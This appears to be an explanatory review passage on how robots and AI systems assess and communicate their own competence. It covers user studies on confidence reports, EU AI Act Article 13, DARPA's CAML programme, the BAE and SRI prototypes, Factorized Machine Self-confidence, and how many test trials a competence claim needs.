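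Before some tasks, participants saw a report rating the robot's confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". A program produced this rating by simulating the task 100 times and comparing the rewards above a minimum level with those below it. The user would normally set this minimum, but the researchers fixed it for everyone.

Letting the robot drive to the end earns 5 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while aborting leaves 2 points, so driving on is better whenever the robot's chance of success is above 40%. With Marvin's payoffs, the break-even point was 80%. The instructions defined "fair confidence" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations, which would be enough to let the robot drive in this game but far too little to accept Marvin's answer. None of these experiments tested whether people decide better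 when they know the standard behind a verdict, so the case for stating it rests on this kind of arithmetic.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with accurate reports than with none, a moderate effect by the researchers' measure. They also aborted more often, which may have been sensible, since aborting a task that would fail saves 2 points. They did more of the steering when the report was bad and less when it was good. Their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose only slightly, and neither increase was significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25). But the abstract of *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), a conference paper from later that year, lists increased trust among the benefits of such reports.

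### When the statement is wrong

In the grid experiment, Conlon and colleagues gave some participants reports chosen at random. People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. An operator may therefore follow a report that has no basis, and with only one report has no way to notice this.

Sarter and a colleague found similar harm in a flight simulator study of aids that help pilots handle ice building up on the aircraft. Accurate information improved the pilots' handling of the ice, but inaccurate information made it worse than at baseline. The loss was largest in unfamiliar icing conditions, and it was larger with command displays, which show the pilot what to do, than with status displays, which describe the situation. They recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

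This finding is in some tension with Cabrera and colleagues' advice that descriptions of an AI's behaviour should be "actionable", meaning that they suggest whether and how to override it. A statement could satisfy both by giving the condition as well as the suggested response. For example, "Steer manually at night, because the camera often misses obstacles on unlit roads" lets a driver on a well-lit road notice that the reason may not apply. Neither study tested this combination.

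People can also misunderstand an accurate statement. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, 2022) proposes separate measures for how well a robot assesses itself, how well it communicates the result and how well the person understands it. A fall in failures, as in the grid experiment, reflects all three, so it can't show which one to improve.

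### Warnings during use

Conlon and colleagues warn that a report of a robot's competence made before a task can quickly become outdated if the task is longer or more complex, leading people to push the robot beyond its limits. Operators then need an update while the system is running.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw continually updated information on the aid's confidence in its ability to do its job. According to slides by Taylor summarising the study, the display plotted the current confidence level and how it had changed over time. Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

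McGuirl and Sarter argue that operators who know only a system's overall reliability have difficulty deciding in each case whether to follow its advice. But their comparison group didn't know how reliability varied with the conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether live confidence information is better than a good statement of reliability made beforehand, or whether pilots would benefit from having both.

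The drawback of constant updates is that people start to ignore frequent alerts. Taylor also summarises a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada, who showed cues only when a person seemed to trust the system too much or too little. People adjusted their trust better with any of the cues than with none.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a program updates the robot's self-assessment when observations differ enough from predictions. Before the task, the program simulates it and stores the predicted positions for each moment. During the task, it compares each observation with the prediction using a surprise index, the total probability that the model gave to outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the index falls below a threshold, the program runs new simulations from the robot's current position and issues a new self-assessment.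 The robot's rating can therefore fall mid-task if it meets an unexpected obstacle, or rise if the ground is easier than expected.

The threshold is hard to set. Even if the model's predictions were exactly right, the index would fall below 0.05 on about one check in twenty. With that threshold, a robot that checked once a second would run about three needless reassessments a minute. A lower threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss some real changes. The program also monitors only the quantities that its designer listed. If the list contains the robot's position but nothing about its camera, a fogged lens won't trigger a warning until the robot goes off course.

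Conlon and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, and showed that it was workable in a small demonstration with a human operator. Unlike the grid experiment, their work did not measure whether people make better decisions with the new reports.

### Conditions nobody has tested

Cabrera and colleagues noticed that people who saw notes about the AI's weak groups also seemed to rely on it more for items without a note than people who saw no notes at all. The difference was not significant, but it suggests that people may take a missing note as a sign that the AI is reliable. This was harmless in the experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the items without a note. In practice, an item may lack a warning because the system handles it well or because nobody has checked. An operator can tell which only if the statement lists the untested conditions, as the driving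 system's statement does for rain and snow.

Some conditions have been tested, but only a little. In DARPA's announcement, Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy in these conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other has 99% accuracy but has done it fewer than 100 times.

If the less experienced car was right 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is very likely above 94%, while the more experienced car's is almost certainly below 93%. The small number of runs is a weaker reason for caution than the possibility that all 99 came from a few streets and one kind of rain. A useful statement of competence would therefore describe the range of conditions tested as well as the number of runs.

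### Two forms of declared limits already in use

Carmakers and regulators already use one kind of declared limit, the operational design domain. J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International, defines it as the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to function. These can include geography, time of day, weather, and features of the road or traffic. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), voluntary guidance from the US road safety agency NHTSA, recommends that companies document each system's domain, including road types and speeds, and make the vehicle move to a safe state if it ends up outside it. California's 2018 rules for putting driverless cars on public roads require manufacturers to disclose the domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it.

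Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to give instructions for use to the organisations that use it. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as including the context and conditions of use. They must also state the level of accuracy that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

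| | Operational design domain | Instructions for use under Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Places, times, weather, roads and traffic for which the system was designed | Intended purpose, and known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy |
| Performance | No accuracy figure | Expected accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people |
| Kinds of failure | Not included | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
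| During use | Safe stop or handover to a driver on leaving the domain | Measures for human oversight |
| Untested conditions | Outside the domain, unless the maker includes them | No explicit duty to list them |

An operational design domain works well for deciding where to run a system. Operators can usually recognise its boundaries, and it has a built-in response for when the car crosses them. It is also cautious by default, since rain is excluded until the maker includes it. But it doesn't give error rates, which operators need because mistakes are more serious for some of them than for others. An operator for whom mistakes are more serious could not learn from "daylight, dry roads" that the driving system is wrong on one daylight image in forty.

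Article 13 requires figures, but a provider could meet much of the duty with one overall accuracy level and a list of circumstances that lower it. The article doesn't require the accuracy under each circumstance. For the driving system, such instructions might read "90% accurate; darkness may reduce accuracy", which would leave out the 60% accuracy in darkness that an operator planning a night service needs to know. The provisions on specific groups of people and on foreseeable risks could require more detail, depending on how regulators interpret them.

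Providers have some time to work this out. Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

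Article 13 would not directly cover the driving system even then. The Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval law, although the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 13 would not require the maker of the kind of machine DARPA had in mind to state where the machine fails.

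## How competence statements are built and tested

Makers and regulators write a machine's limits in an operational design domain or in instructions for use. In 2019 DARPA announced a programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), that aimed to have machines work out their own limits and describe them to their operators.

### The CAML programme

Later in 2019, DARPA awarded contracts worth $4.7 million to SRI International, $6 million to Raytheon BBN, $5.4 million to Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and $4.9 million to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (*Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*). DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

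DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a summary of the call for proposals, divides the work into four technical areas. The first is memory, in which a system must discover the conditions it meets in operation and remember its experiences in them. The second is task strategies, which are general patterns in the system's behavior, and the conditions that control them. DARPA's example for a self-driving car is "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". In the third area, systems must combine both kinds of knowledge into competency statements that people can understand. The fourth is demonstrations on military platforms.

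A competency statement had to describe the system's strategies as well as its expected performance. The driving system's statement doesn't describe any strategies, although they would help an operator. An operator who knows that a car slows down on dirt roads can plan for a late arrival, and can tell that something is wrong if the car drives fast on one.

DARPA now lists the programme as complete, and its page gives the aims but no results. The evidence comes from papers by the contractors and other researchers with DARPA funding.

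### The BAE Systems prototype

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a prototype that BAE Systems built for a simulated self-driving car. The prototype assesses a separate neural network, based on the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, that estimates the distance to obstacles. The car has to manoeuvre if an obstacle is within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in a simulator, in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

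The prototype first needs a record of how the network behaves. For each training image, BAE measured the error in the estimated distance and the pattern of activity inside the network. BAE then grouped similar patterns and called each group a strategy. This is a looser use of the word than in DARPA's dirt-road rule, because the network only estimates distances and does not control speed.

The prototype then learns which conditions matter using hierarchical Dirichlet processes, a statistical method for finding topics in collections of documents. Given newspaper articles, the method might find that "goal", "league" and "referee" tend to occur together, and describe each article as a mixture of such topics. Nobody has to decide in advance how many topics there are. With images, the topics are combinations of visual features. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of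 Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020), BAE's topics included "dark", "rain" and "shiny", and users could review past experiences and label them.

Planer and Sierchio also gave the method each image's strategy and error, and report that this produced much more useful conditions. Without that information, the method would pick out whatever varies most between images, such as the colour of the landscape, even if that didn't affect the network.

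In the last step, BAE trained models to predict the network's strategy and error from the conditions. When a new image arrives, the prototype works out the mixture of conditions, predicts how well the network will do, and compares the prediction with the operator's requirement. For example, the operator might require the network to detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny. If the network is likely to miss that requirement, the prototype suggests another course of action, such as manual control.

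Predicted strategies allow a further check. Suppose the network normally uses strategy 1 on dark images and has only used strategy 8 in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 on a dark image, it is probably treating the image incorrectly. An operator could not learn this from a confidence score, which might be high whichever strategy the network used.

The prototype also warns operators of unfamiliar surroundings when the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the current mixture of topics and those in its memory is significantly high. BAE expected this to reveal damaged sensors too, because their images would look unlike the training data. But the alert depends on what the topics describe. BAE says its memory shrinks video by a factor of 40,000 or more, and that compression might lose a small warning symbol in the corner of an image.

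### What BAE measured

BAE reported results for three of CAML's four measures, from the second year of the programme:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the prototype identify the conditions that affect performance? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Does it predict the network's strategy? | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution over strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the network's performance? | 80% for a short summary, 99% with all learned conditions |
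| Reliability | How often does the network meet the operator's requirements? | No figure |

The researchers could calculate the coverage figure because they had set the simulator's weather and light themselves, which gave them a complete list of conditions to compare with the prototype's. Nobody has such a list for a real road, so the figure can't be calculated there.

Correctness rose to 100% when the prototype could predict how often the network would use each strategy, instead of naming just one. The network can respond differently under the same conditions, so a single prediction is bound to be wrong sometimes. But a predicted distribution is harder to prove wrong, and Planer and Sierchio don't say how closely it had to match the network's behavior to count as correct.

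BAE scored fidelity with the Brier score, so a competence statement itself has to be calibrated to score well. Planer and Sierchio don't explain how they converted the Brier score, for which 0 is best, into a percentage. If they subtracted it from 1, a fidelity of 80% means a Brier score of 0.20, which isn't much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

The prototype reached 99% only when it used the full set of learned conditions. It dropped to 80% when it summarised performance over a few combinations of conditions so that a person could read the result. The driving system shows why a summary loses accuracy. Forecasting 60% for every night image gives a Brier score of 0.24, while forecasting 70% for lit streets and 30% for unlit roads improves the score to 0.21.

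The difference of 0.03 is grouping loss. Like a confidence score, a short competence statement pools cases that differ, but its readers can see which cases it pools. One compromise would be to show people the short statement and use the full one to decide when to alert them.

Fidelity alone would be a poor measure. The statement "90% right in all conditions" is perfectly calibrated for the driving system, but its coverage would be zero because it names no condition. CAML shows this failure because it measures fidelity and coverage separately.

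All these figures come from BAE's own tests, on simulated images and a single task. Planer and Sierchio also report measuring the network's competency on its training data, where networks usually do better than on new images. They don't say whether the evaluation used new images.

### Conditions in a computer battle

At SRI International, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio tested an agent that had learned by trial and error to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II (*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In 1,000 randomly generated battles, the agent achieved its main goal, destroying the enemy's command centre, 36% of the time. It lost all its units in 25% of the battles and ran out of time in the rest.

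To find out which conditions accounted for the 36%, the researchers calculated five quantities at each moment of each battle. These included value, the agent's estimate of how well it would do from there, and confidence, which is high when the agent strongly prefers one action. The researchers compared every pair of battles by how these quantities rose and fell, allowing for differences in speed, and grouped similar battles together. The grouping used neither the results of the battles nor the units on the map.

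The seven groups nevertheless matched conditions that a person could see. The main division was between battles the agent started with Marines and those it started with Marauders, two kinds of infantry. In one group, the Marines captured a building that supplied them with aircraft, which flew over the obstacles and destroyed the command centre. In others, the agent captured a building that supplied tanks, which then only wandered around.

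Average confidence differed much less than average value between some of these groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, average confidence was 0.36 in the group where aircraft destroyed the command centre and 0.31 in a group where the Marines either attacked an unprotected command centre or died attacking something else. Average value was 0.04 in the first group and −0.39 in the second.

An operator could use these results to choose where to send the agent, by looking for maps with the building that supplies aircraft. But Sequeira and colleagues don't give a success rate for each group, so the results provide the conditions for a competence statement but not the performance figures.

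The study also had no human participants. In an earlier study, two of the same researchers showed people video clips of moments selected using such quantities. Some quantities conveyed the agent's strengths and weaknesses better than others, and using a variety of them helped people understand what it could do.

### Searching for failure regions

SRI grouped battles by the agent's behaviour. Other algorithms look for failure regions directly, using inputs with known right answers. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs have similar lists, and the algorithm looks for clusters with a high error rate. For the driving system, it might return 150 images, 60 of them mislabelled. A person or a language model then looks for what the images have in common and proposes a name, such as "night". Mozannar and colleagues used a similar search to write the rules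 for their lessons. The miscalibration field also locates regions, but doesn't name them.

The name given to a cluster may be wrong. Suppose that all 150 images show dark roads, but the system fails because the car's headlights reflect off wet asphalt. An operator warned about night driving will needlessly cancel trips on dry nights and may send the car out on wet roads at dusk. An engineer can check the name by collecting new images that fit it. If the system is wrong on 40% of the cluster but only 15% of new night images, "night" doesn't describe the problem. The earlier study by Mozannar's group showed that people often struggle to find the right name.

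Some clusters of errors arise by chance. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of all inputs and has no weak areas, and an algorithm examines 1,000 separate groups of 50 inputs. The groups contain five errors on average, but there is a 96% chance that at least one contains 12 or more, an error rate of at least 24%. An algorithm that reports the worst group it finds will therefore report a failure region even when there is none. The engineer needs to measure that group's error rate again on inputs that were not used in the search.

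New data of this kind can confirm or refute a failure region the search has found, but the search cannot find a region where its data contain no inputs, such as images from a car whose camera heater has failed.

### Factorized Machine Self-confidence

Israelsen and colleagues start from the standard a machine has to meet, whereas the methods described so far start from its past behaviour. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-confidence, is for machines that plan a sequence of actions. They define a machine's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects if the machine is to perform tasks to a desired standard. The evaluator can be a user, a designer, a city official or a computer program. The same delivery truck can therefore be competent for a bakery that tolerates late deliveries and incompetent for one that doesn't.

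They divide a machine's assessment of its own competence into five factors:

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the machine translate the user's wishes into the right task? |
| Model and data validity | Does its model of the world match what it observes? |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? |
| Outcome assessment | Is its plan likely to lead to acceptable results? |
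| Past performance | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? |

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for solver quality and outcome assessment. They describe the other three factors as harder to define and leave most of the work on them for later.

For outcome assessment, the machine simulates the task many times and records a number z for each run, such as the total reward. The evaluator sets z*, the lowest acceptable value. The machine then calculates two averages over all runs. U is the average amount by which z exceeds z*, counting runs below z* as zero. L is the average amount by which z falls short, counting runs above z* as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

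outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L).

The score is 1 if every run beats the standard and −1 if every run falls short. It is positive whenever the average result is better than the standard, because U − L is the average of z minus z*.

In the driving example, driving on costs 0 if the path is clear and 5 if it is blocked, and stopping costs 1. With costs written as negative rewards, an operator who wants driving on to do at least as well as stopping would set z* at −1. By day, U is 0.975 × 1 = 0.975 and L is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, so the score is 0.81. At night, U is 0.6 and L is 1.6, so the score is −0.45. The combined score for day and night is 0.38, which hides the bad result at night. Outcome assessment therefore needs separate figures for each condition, just as accuracy does.

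The score can also hide rare disasters. Suppose another system is right 99% of the time, but each mistake brings a loss of 45. Then U is 0.99, L is 0.01 × 44 = 0.44, and the score is again 0.38. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest versions of the formula that give more weight to large losses. If one accident could ruin an operator, they would need such a version or the full range of simulated results.

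If a task can only succeed or fail, a simpler version of the score uses just the probabilities, subtracting the chance of failure from the chance of success. A 90% chance of success gives 0.8. In this form, outcome assessment is a confidence score for a whole task, put on a different scale and available before the task begins.

### The doughnut truck

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate their framework with a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it. The truck gets 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step. With z* set at 0, it has to arrive uncaught within ten steps to meet the standard.

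In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the truck followed the best possible plan and still got caught slightly more often than it arrived, so its outcome assessment was below zero. The truck would count as competent under Vashistha and Farahi's definition, since no other truck could do better, but it does not meet the evaluator's standard. On other networks, the outcome assessment rose as the roads offered more ways to escape.

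A bad score can also mean that the machine hasn't planned well. Israelsen and colleagues had the truck follow an unfinished plan on the road network with the most escape routes. The truck got the worst possible score, −1, although the roads were easy. Without further information, an operator would blame the roads.

Solver quality is meant to reveal such cases. It compares the machine's results with those of a trusted planner, which has more computing time or memory than the machine can use on the road. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two do equally well. The trusted planner can't solve every task in advance, so Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how well the planner would do on a new one.

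One comparison tested planners that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as a trusted planner that looked 9 ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, planners that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did far worse than a trusted one that looked 25 ahead. A competence statement for these planners should therefore include the size of the map as a condition.

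The reports also seem to help people. In one experiment, 255 Mechanical Turk participants acted as supervisors and decided whether to approve or cancel each of the truck's deliveries. Those who saw both scores, translated into words, did significantly better than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck.

### Errors in the machine's own model

Every score in this framework comes from simulations the machine runs with its own model of the world. If the model is wrong, the machine can be confidently wrong about its competence. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate their ability at it. They recommend checking predicted success rates against real results with the Brier score. A good Brier score doesn't mean the machine is good at the task. A truck that always predicts the gang will catch it,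 and is always caught, has a perfect Brier score.

In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) tested what happens when part of the model becomes out of date. A simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places, avoiding craters and dust that interfered with its sensors. It made 100 attempts with each of three methods: choosing a destination at random, choosing the one with the best outcome assessment at the start, and repeatedly checking its surroundings and reassessing when the number of craters or dust zones in view was surprising.

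When the map was accurate, the two methods that used outcome assessment did equally well and made significantly more deliveries than random choice. When the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without telling the robot, the method with reassessment made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a second experiment, the robot's stated chance of success fell when the researchers added obstacles during the journey and rose when they removed them.

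The robot's model was an exact copy of the simulated world except for the locations of the new obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that reassessment can correct an outdated map, but not that it can correct a wrong model of how the robot moves or how dust affects its sensors. A robot with such a model might detect a surprise, run new simulations with the same model and get another wrong answer.

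Engineers can also learn the model from data instead of writing the rules of the world by hand. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) trains neural networks on recorded runs and uses them to simulate the machine's behaviour until the end of the task. But as with the classifiers discussed earlier, the networks' predictions are not guaranteed to hold in conditions missing from the recordings.

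### How many trials a claim needs

Someone eventually has to compare a competence statement with real outcomes. DARPA justified CAML partly by arguing that the complexity of learning systems makes traditional verification increasingly unrealistic for end users. The arithmetic of testing even a modest claim supports that argument.

Suppose an engineer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time in one condition. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power n. For n = 299 this is 4.95%, the first value below 5%. A system with a lower true rate is even less likely to produce such a run, so 299 successes without a failure are enough to support the claim. For a claimed success rate p, the required number is ln(0.05)/ln(p), rounded up.

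A single failure raises the number of trials needed to 473. An engineer who plans only 299 therefore needs a system much better than the claim. A system that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. The less experienced car in DARPA's rainy-night example could have had at most 99 successes, and even a perfect record of 99 would support a claim of only 97%.

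The calculation assumes independent trials, but images from one drive are not independent because they share the same road, weather and lens. If the system tends to get all 30 images of a scene right or all of them wrong, then 299 images count as only about ten independent trials, which would support a claim of about 74%.

Each added condition multiplies the work of testing, because conditions can occur together. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as darkness, rain, fog and a dirty lens, can occur in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

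| Claimed success rate | Successes needed in one combination | Trials for all 1,024 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29,696 |
| 99% | 299 | 306,176 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,066,880 |

Even these numbers are too low if the engineer wants 95% confidence in the whole table. A system that fell just short of 99% in every combination would still pass in about 51 of them by luck. To limit the chance of any such mistake to 5%, the engineer needs 988 successes in each combination, or just over a million trials in total.

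BAE's simulated dataset was large compared with most road tests, but the 40,000 images outside the network's training set would give only 39 images for each of 1,024 combinations. Succeeding on all 39 independent trials supports a claim of about a 93% success rate.

### Testing fewer combinations

The simplest way to reduce the number of trials is to narrow the statement. If the maker declares the system unfit for fog, snow and dirty lenses, seven of the ten conditions remain, which gives 128 combinations and requires 38,272 trials at the 99% level. This requires no assumption about the system's behaviour, but the operator can't use the system in any of the excluded conditions. Testers can also drop combinations of conditions that never occur together.

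Software engineers often use combinatorial testing, which tries every combination of a few conditions at a time instead of every combination of all of them. For ten yes/no conditions, six test settings are enough to cover every combination of any two. In the first setting, all ten conditions are absent. Each condition is then present in a different three of the remaining five settings, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three settings out of five.

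Any two conditions, such as darkness and rain, are both absent in the first setting. Each is present in a different set of three of the other five settings. Two such sets must overlap, so at least one setting has both darkness and rain. Because the sets differ, another setting has darkness without rain, and another has rain without darkness. With 299 trials in each setting, the whole test takes 1,794 trials instead of 306,176.

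The saving depends on the assumption that no failure needs three or more conditions at once. If the camera works in any two of darkness, rain and a dirty lens but not in all three, the six settings may miss the problem, because they include only some combinations of three. Every setting after the first also has six conditions present, so the test never covers a pair of conditions, or rain alone, without others. If the system passes with rain and five other conditions, the engineer has to assume that it would also pass with rain alone.

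This approach suits software bugs that appear every time their conditions are met, since one run is enough to reveal them. A machine-learning system's errors often occur only some of the time, so each setting needs hundreds of trials, and a high error rate in one setting doesn't show which of its six conditions is responsible.

A statistical model can estimate performance in untested combinations of conditions. One common model assumes that each condition multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by a fixed factor. With ten conditions it has eleven unknown numbers, one for the odds when no condition is present and one for each condition. Engineers can estimate these from far fewer trials than testing all 1,024 combinations would require, because every trial in the dark contributes to the estimate for darkness, whatever the weather.

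Suppose engineers test the driving system in daytime rain and find that it is right 90% of the time. Its odds of success are 39 to 1 on dry days, 9 to 1 on rainy days and 1.5 to 1 on dry nights. Rain therefore divides the odds by 4.3. Dividing the dry-night odds by the same factor gives about 0.35 to 1, or a success rate of 26% on rainy nights, although the car has never driven on one.

This estimate assumes that rain does the same damage at night as by day. If headlights reflecting off wet roads blind the camera, the true rate may be close to zero. If darkness already hides most of what rain would hide, it may be well above 26%. Engineers can check with 100 trials on rainy nights, which would give a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. They could also add a separate effect for every pair of conditions to the model. This adds 45 unknown numbers, still far fewer than 1,024, but it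 assumes that three conditions together have no effect beyond their individual and pairwise effects.

BAE's prototype also predicts performance with a model, so some of its predictions may be for combinations of conditions that are rare or absent in its data. An operator can't tell from the prediction alone whether it is based on thousands of similar images or on the model's assumptions. For the driving system, an engineer could write "26% on rainy nights, estimated from dry nights and rainy days" next to "60% on dry nights, measured", so that the operator knows which figure to check first.

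A computer can easily run 306,176 simulated trials without putting anyone in danger. Engineers must then assume that the system fails about as often in the simulator as on the road. They can test this in a few settings by running the same trials in both places. Suppose the system completes 299 real trials in the rain without a failure, and the simulator gives a success rate of 99.5%. The two results are compatible, but the real trials are also compatible with a true success rate of 99%, which would mean twice as many failures. For rare failures, checking the simulator takes nearly as many real trials as testing the system directly, and agreement in the rain is only indirect evidence that the simulator is accurate in fog.
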